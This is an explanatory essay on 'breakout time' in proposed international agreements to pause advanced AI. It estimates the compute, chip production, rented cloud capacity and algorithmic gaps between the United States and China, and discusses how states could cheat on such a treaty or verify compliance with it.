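# Unequal breakout times and the stability of an AI agreement

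## What is a breakout time, and why would it differ between the parties?

A breakout time is the time a state would need to reach a forbidden capability after deciding to cheat on or leave an agreement. In nuclear arms control, the 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep that country at least one year away from a bomb, so that other governments could notice an attempt and stop it. *AI Breakout Time* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the same design to a pause in advanced AI. The parties would cap development according to breakout time rather than at its current level, choosing a ceiling low enough that a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would still need two to three years to reach dangerous capability.

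That target assumes a typical team. A real agreement would bind particular states, which differ in chips, chip factories, algorithms and skilled people. Under the same ceiling, one party might need weeks to break out and another years.

No agreement limiting AI capability is in force. In September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* reported that worry about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' upcoming meeting. Possible terms for an agreement exist only in proposals, and two of these are detailed enough to test.

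### Two proposals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival, published the stricter one in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty measures training runs in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations they use. It would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP, less than the roughly 4 × 10^24 used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored site. The treaty would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, but existing chips could go on running existing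 models. The halt could last for decades. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario that it recommends but does not predict. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029. According to *A short summary of AI 2040*, each country declares its computing infrastructure, and the whole world suspends new training runs during the negotiations. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the later steps. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, move existing chips into licensed data centres that the other side audits, and then raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they pause at the level of the best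 human experts, and superintelligence follows in 2040. The stock of chips keeps growing throughout, in places where the rival could destroy it, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

The institute's draft would halt AI development at a low level of capability and keep it there, so a party that cheated would still be far from the dangerous level. Plan A would pause development much closer to that level, with far more chips in the world, so it depends more on detecting cheating and responding to it quickly.

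### From the decision to the answer

Suppose a party decides on day 0 to break out, and the others learn of it on day 60. The detection time is 60 days. The others then need 30 days to do something that changes the outcome, such as restarting their own programmes or disabling the offender's data centres. This response time ends on day 90. The breakout margin is the breakout time minus the detection time and the response time. If the breakout would reach its goal on day 120, the margin is 30 days. If it would reach its goal on day 80, the margin is minus 10 days and the response comes too late.

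If breakout takes 120 days and a response takes 30, the breakout must be discovered within the first 90 days, called the response window, for the response to finish in time.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts this into a condition for a paused leader whose follower secretly advances. Let D be the delay before detection, ℓ the delay in carrying out the response, R the time left until the pause ends anyway, and T the time the follower needs to catch up. The leader restarts while still ahead if

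min(D + ℓ, R) < T.

The condition includes R because a leader that detects no violation will still restart on the agreed date. A short agreement therefore limits the damage from poor monitoring.

Response time includes deliberation as well as action. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment on verifying the START nuclear treaty, which separated collecting information, evaluating the strategic significance of any cheating, and having countermeasures ready in time. Governments can lose weeks on the evaluation. *AI Breakout Time* asks for two to three years largely for this reason. Its author wants the true figure to be at least one year, so that slow institutions can react, and expects any estimate to be badly off. If an estimate of three years were three times too long, the true figure would still meet that minimum, whereas the same error in a one-year estimate would leave only four months, which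 is too short. The author admits that the one-year minimum is somewhat arbitrary.

### Open and secret breakout

In an open breakout, a party seizes the chips it has declared, expels the inspectors and leaves the agreement. Everyone knows at once, so the margin is breakout time minus response time. In a secret breakout, the party stays in the agreement while using chips it never declared or concealing what it does with declared ones.

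Inspection does little to stop a country that breaks out openly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for finding covert violations do not prevent overt ones. For those, they rely on export controls and on enforcement that starts with diplomacy and sanctions and may end with disrupting the offender's AI project. *Article VI*, a commentary on draft treaty terms for chip production, considers a slower breakout, in which a country joins, builds up a chip industry under the treaty's protection, and then withdraws. The commentary recommends tighter limits on chip-making equipment than on chips, because AI chips are useful for only a few years, whereas a factory can produce them for many.

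How fast an open breakout could go depends on what the parties have accumulated during the agreement. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* works this out for Plan A, where the world's computing capacity grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems build ever better successors, and the AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes it about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. The defector could also start using, almost immediately, every algorithm that the agreement had allowed researchers to publish but not to use, and a response time of even a few days would be too long.

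Cheating with hidden chips would be slower. Astral Codex Ten reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a cheat using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the scenario's authors, gives a colleague's median estimate that a competent covert Chinese project could divert roughly 0.5% of the world's compute. The author puts the chance that a covert project overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the others to act, at around 20%, and the chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50%. These are personal judgements, and a deal can decay without anyone racing to build superintelligence, but they suggest that an agreement built only to catch hidden chips would guard against the less likely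 failure.

Hidden use of declared chips could be worse than either, because it would be as fast as an open breakout and discovered as late as a secret one. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working inside laboratories and data centres could make it extremely hard to conduct an unapproved training run unnoticed. Forethought is less confident, particularly once a defector can use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses in the monitoring equipment. The first view is more plausible for present-day AI than for the systems that would be running in the 2030s under Plan A.

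### A rough formula

If a breakout consists of one large training run, its length follows from a division:

breakout time = operations needed ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. For example, suppose a forbidden system needs 10^27 FLOP, and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 40%. A party with 800,000 such chips performs 3.2 × 10^20 useful operations per second and finishes in 3.1 million seconds, or about 36 days. The table adds two smaller parties, and its last column shows the margin if detection and response together take 90 days, as in the earlier example.

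| Party | Chips | Breakout time | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 800,000 | about 36 days | −54 days |
| Medium | 100,000 | about 289 days | +199 days |
| Small | 10,000 | about 7.9 years | about +7.7 years |

All numbers here are invented. Under the same monitoring and the same rule, only the large party can get away with a breakout. The first and last rows could also describe a single country with 800,000 declared chips and 10,000 hidden ones. It would take 36 days to break out openly, or almost eight years using only the hidden chips.

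The formula also helps explain the limit of 16 chips in the institute's draft. At the speed assumed here, 16 chips would reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days but would take about five years to reach the absolute ceiling of 10^24.

The calculation assumes that the chips are already in a working data centre with enough electricity. If they are not, construction takes up most of the breakout time. Scher and colleagues note that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world scrapped its AI chips and the industry that makes them. They nevertheless propose keeping the chips, to preserve the benefits of current AI, and rely on verification and enforcement to compensate for the shorter breakout time.

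The division also assumes that the party knows exactly what to train and succeeds at the first attempt. A real breakout would also use chips for research, small experiments and failed runs. Better algorithms shorten the breakout time. Scher and colleagues report that the operations needed for a given capability have historically fallen threefold each year, so a party whose methods are a year behind needs three times as many operations.

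The need for research also changes the comparison between parties. In the formula, a party with eight times the chips needs one eighth of the time. Gan assumes that research has diminishing returns, so that quadrupling compute only doubles the pace at a given level of capability. Eight times the chips would then make a party a little under three times as fast. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb, that ten times the compute gives five times the speed, implies a factor of about four. Neither figure was measured, but if either is roughly right, chip counts exaggerate the differences in breakout time when a party must make new discoveries rather than complete one known training run.

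Finally, breakout time depends on how capable the AI is at the start. AI systems already help to build their successors, so *AI Breakout Time* argues that going from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous capability will take less time than going from 60% to 80%. A stricter limit on models can therefore substitute for a stricter limit on chips. The essay's guess is that a pause that permits OpenAI's GPT-6 and some maximum number of chips per holder might give about the same breakout time as one that permits only Anthropic's weaker Fable 5.0 but twice as many chips.

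### Three finishing lines

A breakout time also depends on what the party is trying to reach. The target could be a fixed capability, such as a system that can carry out AI research without people. It could also be the level at which a rival has paused, or a lead over that rival long enough to be decisive.

In the example, the medium party's breakout time depends heavily on what it is trying to achieve, even though the state and its chips stay the same. It needs 289 days to complete the forbidden run of 10^27 FLOP. If its rival has paused with a system trained on 10^26 FLOP, it needs only 29 days to match that system. If it would take a run of at least 10^28 FLOP to gain a decisive lead, it needs 7.9 years.

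Gan's model is less mechanical because it includes research and the spread of ideas from leader to follower. The leader pauses when AI automates machine-learning engineering, with the follower six months behind. The numbers are scenario inputs, not estimates of real countries. At the start of the pause, a leader that broke out at full speed would need 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. It would need no time to draw level because it is already ahead. Gan assumes it would need 12 months to gain a decisive lead in one variant and the full 18 in another.

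The follower takes 12 months to draw level with the halted leader, twice its original lag, because it learns less from the leader as the gap closes and must rely on its own slower research. It needs much longer to reach the top of the scale. Even if the follower advances from the first day of a 36-month pause while the leader complies, the leader restarts on schedule and reaches the top first, in month 39.6. The follower's breakout therefore succeeds after a year if breakout means overtaking the leader, but fails if it means reaching the top first. Gan's main results use the first definition, under which a temporary lead is valuable because a state can use it before either side reaches the top.

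The line a government should watch depends on what it fears. Scher and colleagues hold that anyone who builds superintelligence endangers everyone, and on that view only the fixed threshold matters, regardless of who is ahead. A government that mainly fears its rival will watch the other two lines, and may feel threatened by a breakout that is still years away from the capability the treaty was written to prevent.

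## How far apart are the leading states today?

Recent estimates give the United States seven to nine times as much total AI computing capacity as China. The American lead in new chips is larger, more than 20 to one by most estimates, but China builds power supply and data centres faster. These inputs limit different kinds of breakout. A breakout lasting weeks or months depends on the chips a party already has, while one lasting years depends on its chip factories. Chips rented abroad help only while the host allows it. Electricity becomes the limit once a party has more chips than it can power.

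### Installed chips

China publishes no count of its AI chips, so researchers estimate the number from sales figures, shipments and smuggling cases. To add up different types of chip, they convert each to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing its peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100.

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's total computing power at 4.6 million H100e, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian technology site's summary of a Hong Kong newspaper's report. About one million of that is in foreign clouds, and the other 3.6 million or so comes from Chinese-made chips, legal imports and smuggled chips.

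Other counts are lower. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the same kinds of supply and reaches 2.7 million. A second ChinaTalk writer estimated how much compute China's AI services and developers need, and arrived at 2.8 million. The match is weak confirmation, because the second writer admits that this method involves far more guesswork.

Smuggling makes China's compute harder to estimate. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025. Indictments and investigative journalism document nearly 300,000, and the rest is inferred. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute at the time, which implies a total of about two million. If the top of the range is right, that total was almost 50% larger.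 These chips would also be the hardest for inspectors to find, since no exporter's records place them in China.

Analysts usually give a ratio for the United States instead of a count. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one, and Dan Wang's essay in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026) puts it at roughly seven to one. If China has 4.6 million H100e, the midpoint of eight to one implies about 37 million for the United States.

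A country's total number of chips is a poor guide to how many can work on one training run. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined Horinger, one of China's largest AI sites, which the technology company Huawei runs in Inner Mongolia. They measured the cooling equipment in satellite images and used the amount of heat it could remove to estimate how much power the servers could draw. Blurred fans and a plume of water vapour showed which buildings were running, and estimates of Huawei's chip sales suggested which chips were inside. They estimated that the site had about 113,000 Huawei chips, equal to 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest, has about 14 times as much computing power. Only two other Chinese sites seem likely to match Horinger or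 slightly exceed it.

The earlier example assumed a forbidden run of 10^27 FLOP and an imaginary chip about as fast as an H100. By the breakout time formula, that run would take about 26 days at Colossus 2 and 357 at Horinger. Given the uncertainty about its chips, Horinger's time could be anywhere between 205 and 804 days. If China could instead pool all 3.6 million H100e outside the foreign clouds, the run would take eight days.

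Full pooling is unrealistic, because the chips are spread over many sites and companies, and Huawei's and Nvidia's chips run different software. Still, the 45-fold difference between eight days and 357 is larger than any estimate of the gap between the two countries' totals. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, accordingly treats China's ability to concentrate enough compute as more important than its overall supply. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute when the United States could not. If the United States had nine times as much compute as China, China could pool all of its own to match an American company that held a ninth of the US total. A government's power over its companies can therefore offset much of a gap in chips.

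### New chips

Over several years, production matters more than the initial stock. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much faster, so the gap in compute is far wider, with Huawei producing 880,000 H100e and Nvidia 23 million. Even at the high end of Epoch AI's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia, Huawei produces only 6% as much compute as Nvidia. At the central estimates, Nvidia produces the equivalent of Colossus 2 every 18 days, while Huawei would need more than 15 months.

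Huawei's tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI built its estimate by tracing each supply of memory:

| Memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled or smuggled earlier | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

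Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million foreign HBM stacks before American export controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. A country that broke out openly could expect to lose foreign supplies, so its capacity in a long breakout depends more on the chips it can make without them. Counting only chips with Chinese HBM, Epoch AI finds a gap of nearly 200 to one. This overstates the gap if China can also make the slower memory. The 990,000 chips that need no foreign memory run at about half the speed of an H100, which gives roughly 500,000 H100e and a gap of about 46 to one. Even this figure may understate the gap, because slower memory hampers some kinds of work more than others.

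The processors themselves are a second constraint. China's leading chip manufacturer, SMIC, packs about half as many transistors into a given area as Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Epoch AI does not expect Chinese substitutes until after 2030. The chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis forecast in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026.

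Huawei's past chip output is a poor guide to what SMIC can make. SemiAnalysis reported in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that TSMC had made the processors in the vast majority of Huawei's chips of two earlier models, including the type that fills most of Horinger. Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC's wafers through another company, in breach of sanctions. Anyone who took those chips as evidence of what China can manufacture would have underestimated how long it needs to build a new stock on its own.

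The Institute for Progress estimates a wider gap than Epoch AI does. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites the Institute for Progress's estimate that Huawei will produce between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, against 6.89 million for the United States. The B300 is a newer Nvidia chip worth about 2.5 H100s, so Huawei would produce between 155,000 and 400,000 H100e, less than half of what Epoch AI expects. Another Institute for Progress estimate, which assumes no exports to China and no smuggling, has the United States producing 21 to 49 times as much compute as China in 2026. The sources differ on how much Huawei can make but agree that the gap in production is larger than the gap in installed chips. Imports explain much of the difference between the two gaps, since about 65% of the compute that ServerNews reports for China in 2027 would come from American-designed chips.

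These comparisons use peak speed, which is an imperfect measure. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, and Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, could not complete a training run on Huawei chips even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Comparing memory speed instead narrows Huawei's gap, from nearly 200 to one to about 71 to one for chips with Chinese HBM.

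### Chips rented abroad

American law restricts the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies are allowed to rent the same chips in data centres outside China. Cloud providers do not publish how many they rent out this way, so *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only place the number between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The Institute for Progress's figure of one million is near the bottom of that range. The amount China rents could change the ratio of American to Chinese compute more than any other number in the comparison. If it were 9 million, China would have access to 12.6 million H100e in all, and an American stock of 37 million would be only about three times as large.

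Data-centre leases give a partial check. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) expect the capacity that China's largest internet companies lease overseas to double between 2026 and 2029, to almost 4 gigawatts, which implies about 2 gigawatts today. That figure excludes hundreds of thousands of chips that the same companies rent from Western cloud providers.

Chinese firms' access to rented Nvidia chips depends on decisions by Washington and Nvidia. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026 a US agency was mapping how Chinese firms rent the chips. By November, Nvidia had imposed a 51% non-Chinese quota on its cloud partners, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026). Chinese companies were meanwhile reportedly trying to reserve foreign capacity before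 Washington tightened its rules, but *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that this account rests on three unnamed people and that the expected rule is not final. In early December, *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, described American policy as still wavering between strict enforcement and deals with Beijing.

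Rented chips would be nearly useless in an open breakout, because the provider could close a party's accounts the day it left the agreement. They could be valuable in a secret breakout, because a forbidden run might look like ordinary commercial work until somebody examined it. One million rented H100e would add more than a quarter to the 3.6 million China has otherwise, and could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP on their own in about a month. If the provider noticed only afterwards, closing the account would achieve little, since the renter could already have copied the finished model home.

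### Electricity and construction

China is closest to the United States in data centres. Everlyn and colleagues, who track individual buildings, count 56 gigawatts of capacity in the United States at the end of 2026 and more than 24 in China, a ratio of 2.3 to one. Developers in China have set dates for another 20 gigawatts and announced a further 30. The American count comes from a longer-established model, while published estimates for China differ fifteenfold. Both totals include data centres that do no AI work.

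The same authors report that Chinese developers routinely finish a 100-megawatt facility in under a year because they face few public protests or shortages of power and labour. China's grid companies plan to invest more than $746 billion between 2026 and 2030, 40% more than in the previous five years. Yew and Wen (2026) argue in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that this electricity boom could help China narrow the gap.

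Huawei's Horinger site shows the limits of that advantage. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a building-by-building timeline of the site, finds that its buildings took about two years on average from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation. A similar Huawei building elsewhere took about 550 days. Some of the difference may come from what each source counts, since a developer can deliver a hall long before it is filled with servers. Everlyn and colleagues describe high vacancy in Chinese data centres alongside a shortage of AI capacity. China thus has data centre space but lacks the chips to fill it, and more electricity would do little at present to shorten its breakout time.

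Building speed would matter much more if an agreement had closed or dismantled the existing data centres. At Horinger's density, a 100-megawatt facility holds about 48,000 H100e. Ten such facilities, built in parallel over a year, could complete the run of 10^27 FLOP in another two months. Filling them would take more than half of Huawei's 2026 chip output, so a country would need a supply of chips as well as fast builders. If the chips had survived in storage, China would probably have them running sooner than the United States.

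### Why one ratio cannot rank the two

The American advantage ranges from about two to one to nearly 200 to one, depending on the input.

| Comparison | US advantage | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre capacity | 2.3 to 1 | Published figures for China differ fifteenfold |
| Compute the whole country can use | 7–9 to 1 | Rented and smuggled chips |
| Largest AI site, with Horinger for China | about 14 to 1 | 8 to 31, given the range for Horinger |
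| Compute for training | about 16 to 1 | Which chips count as training chips |
| Chips made in 2026, Nvidia and Huawei | about 26 to 1 | At least 17 on Epoch AI's ranges |
| The same, without foreign memory | 46 to nearly 200 to 1 | Whether slower memory will do |

The 16-to-one figure comes from the October study that ServerNews describes. The study also found that the best Chinese models were only about six and a half months behind the American ones, and it attributes the small size of this gap largely to distillation, which means training a model on another's outputs. Compute is evidently a poor measure of how advanced a country's AI already is.

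Even with a perfectly accurate ratio of chips, a government would not know whether it could stop a breakout, because whether the ratio matters depends on the agreement's threshold. Suppose that the United States can pool 37 million H100e and China 3.6 million, and that detection and response together take 90 days, as before. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take the United States less than a day and China eight days, so neither could be stopped in time and the tenfold gap would make no difference. A run of 10^29 FLOP would take the United States 78 days and China 803. Other states could then stop China with almost two years to spare, but their response to an American breakout would come 12 days too late.

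The United States could also fall behind China in a long breakout if war or a blockade closed TSMC's plants in Taiwan. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so American chips are largely made there. The United States would keep its large stock of chips and could still complete a short breakout first, but over several years it would have to rely on the few advanced factories outside Taiwan, while China's SMIC kept producing.

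### Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea

According to *Chip Wars* (2025), a collection of charts from the bank MUFG, the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together have enormous advantages in chip software, design, equipment and high-end manufacturing. Several of these allies have few AI chips of their own. Everlyn and colleagues put all of Asia and the Pacific outside China at about 15 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, just over a quarter of the American figure.

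Installed chips understate Taiwan's capacity for a breakout, because most of Nvidia's output passes through Taiwanese factories. One week of that output in 2026 is about 440,000 H100e, more than five times the capacity of Horinger. If the Taiwanese government seized a few weeks of production, it would have enough chips for a serious breakout, provided it also had the memory, data centres and electricity. Chip buyers would notice the missing deliveries almost at once. South Korea is in a similar position with HBM, which Samsung and SK Hynix make there, but it would still need processors.

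The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the most advanced lithography machines. The Netherlands couldn't use them for a quick breakout of its own, because it has no factory that can make advanced AI chips, but it can add years to another country's breakout by withholding them. Huawei has depended on Korean memory, Taiwanese wafers and American, Dutch and Japanese equipment, so each of these governments has had some influence over how quickly China could build up its stock of AI chips. If an agreement left them out, the length of a long breakout would depend partly on non-members.

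The number of such states depends on how broadly the industry is defined. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) also includes raw materials, gas turbines, older kinds of chip and telecommunications equipment. Most of these affect how fast a country can expand over years, but they would hardly affect a breakout that used chips already running.

### Hosts of foreign data centres

The Gulf states, mainly the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, have the money, energy and permissive planning rules to build large data centres quickly. Their chips come from American suppliers, and much of the computing serves foreign companies. Some Southeast Asian countries also host foreign companies' servers, and Bot Mutiny relays reports that smaller Chinese developers are looking for capacity there.

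Reliable national figures are scarce. Everlyn and colleagues give about 14 gigawatts for Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined, which is only an upper limit for the Gulf. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the organization's database of chip imports, which uses customs and production data to estimate where the world's chips are. Such records can show which country chips entered, but the host country's breakout time depends on who controls those chips afterwards.

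A host could seize the machines. With 100,000 H100e, it would need 289 days to complete the 10^27 FLOP run, like the medium-sized party in the earlier example. It would probably need longer, because the owners would recall their engineers and the suppliers would stop sending parts and software. The host also could not hide the seizure from the owners, so other governments would have most of those 289 days to respond.

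Hosts may matter more for what they allow their tenants to do. A host government could help conceal a breakout by ignoring a tenant's forbidden training run, but admitting inspectors would remove that cover. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) expect the location of AI infrastructure to shape the global balance of power and warn that democracies have only a narrow window to pull ahead.

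### Countries with neither

Most countries have no large stock of AI chips and supply nothing irreplaceable to the chip industry. All of Latin America has about 2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, one twenty-eighth of the American total, and most of it is presumably not used for AI. Such a country would have to buy or smuggle chips before it could break out. Even with 10,000 H100e, it would need almost eight years to complete the 10^27 FLOP run, like the small party in the earlier example.

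These countries could still shorten another country's breakout time by serving as a route for smuggled chips or hosting an undeclared data centre. One million smuggled H100e, about a fortieth of what the United States may have, would complete the same run in 29 days if a larger country had buildings with electricity ready for them.

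## Can equal chip caps hide unequal breakout times?

Two parties with the same number of chips can have very different breakout times, because one may need far less compute to train the same system. Suppose an agreement limits A and B to 100,000 chips each, of the same kind as in the earlier examples. A needs 10^27 FLOP to train the forbidden system, which takes 289 days. B has better training methods and needs a third as much compute, so it finishes in about 96 days. If detection and response together still take 90 days, other governments have 199 days to spare against A but only six against B.

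Effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of a party's algorithms, captures this difference. With A's methods as the standard, B's 100,000 chips are equivalent to 300,000. Lowering the cap to 50,000 chips each would give other governments more time, but A would need 579 days and B 193, so the ratio between their breakout times would not change. Negotiators could try to adjust the caps for efficiency, but inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can measure what a rival's researchers know.

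### Where the advantage comes from

B's advantage might be unpublished training methods, which would work on whatever chips the agreement left it. It might also be a stored model, which consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. If B had kept the weights from a run that was two-thirds complete when the agreement began, it would need only 96 more days even with A's methods. Stored models can also write training data and help with research, so a party with better ones would do more with the same chips.

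Breakout time also depends on the experiments each side ran before the cap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, not final training runs. Some methods also save more compute in large runs than in small ones, so a company that can run only small tests may misjudge them. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. An agreement could equalize chips within months, but the side that had spent more would keep what it had learned, including which ideas had failed. The other side would have to repeat some of that work under the cap, which would make its breakout longer than the simple division suggests.

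Experienced teams are harder to compare. Epoch AI believes that the companies with the most compute probably also have the best researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes the two countries' access to talent as very similar. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American champions and dozens of strong Chinese developers. Salaries reflect what companies can offer in peacetime, but a government that broke out could order people from many companies into one project. The number of experienced teams might then matter more than the quality of the best one.

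### How far apart are the two countries' methods?

Nobody can observe a country's training methods directly, so analysts compare the capabilities of its models. According to Epoch AI, whose index combines many tests, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) used the same index to estimate that Kimi K3 matched what American models had achieved about five months earlier.

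That figure is backward-looking. A follower planning to catch up with a paused leader needs to know how long it will take to reach the leader's present level. scaling01 forecast that Chinese developers would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview roughly nine to 11 months after its release in April 2026. That forecast gap is about twice the backward-looking figure.

Some measures show almost no gap between American and Chinese models. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero Stanford report shows* (2026) cites a Stanford University finding that the best American model led by only 2.7% in March 2026. A small difference in scores can still take months to close, and the measured gap depends on the choice of tests. On another popular index, which gives much of its weight to short coding tasks, scaling01 found that Kimi K3 was only about six weeks behind.

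The number of operations needed has historically fallen by a factor of three each year, so B's advantage amounts to a one-year lead. At that rate, a party whose methods are seven months behind needs 1.9 times as many operations, and one 14 months behind needs 3.6 times as many. But China's models lag partly because its developers have less compute, and equal caps would remove that handicap. China's methods may lag American ones by less than its models do, or may even be ahead.

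DeepSeek's R1 is some evidence for this. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's comparable o1 took ten times as many operations to train. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as intensely focused on getting more from scarce chips and memory. Interconnects credits them with only slightly greater efficiency, which it attributes to necessity. R1 also came after o1, so DeepSeek had a successful example to follow. It is therefore unclear whether the United States or China would be in B's position under an equal cap.

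### How advantages leak

Competitors can often reproduce a breakthrough once they know it is possible. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of o1.

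Researchers who change employers take methods with them. Because these moves go in both directions, and rich companies also read the papers of poorer ones, Epoch AI doubts that copying could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Under equal caps, copying would only need to close the gap in methods, so it could matter more than it does in today's race.

Anyone can download a fully trained open-weight model. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026 the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. An agreement could forbid new releases but could not recall the copies already made. Even a country with no AI industry would therefore start a breakout with a model that was only months behind the best ones when the agreement was signed, though it would still need chips to improve it.

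Espionage could close the gap without inspectors noticing. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes advanced American AI research as vulnerable to spying and sabotage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party. If A stole B's methods, A's breakout time would fall from 289 days to 96, but inspectors would still count 100,000 chips.

### How much does distillation explain?

In September 2026, American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training their own models on the outputs of American ones. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's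 knowledge. The companies hid their identities by going through resellers, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development.

People close to the industry disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters report, cites an unnamed American official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason. Two unnamed people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

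The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. This is weak evidence, because the amount of text a company collects does not show how much its models improved. Some of the models the agencies list for DeepSeek, such as GPT-5, came out after R1, so they cannot have contributed to the original version of R1.

In February 2026, Anthropic published more detailed figures, counting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only 150,000. Interconnects considers DeepSeek's share too small to matter much. It estimates that the other two companies obtained between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens, enough to improve their models noticeably, but does not regard distillation as crucial to Chinese companies' capabilities. Anthropic's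 count covers only Claude, so the total for all American models must be higher.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, gives a further, technical reason to doubt that distillation explains most of the progress. It argues that distilled examples mainly give a model a starting point, and that the largest gains come from reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers and learns from its own successes. Another model's answers cannot replace those attempts. DeepSeek trained one reasoning model without any starting examples, although the process was less efficient. If Chinese companies lost access to American models, they could pay experts at home to write examples instead.

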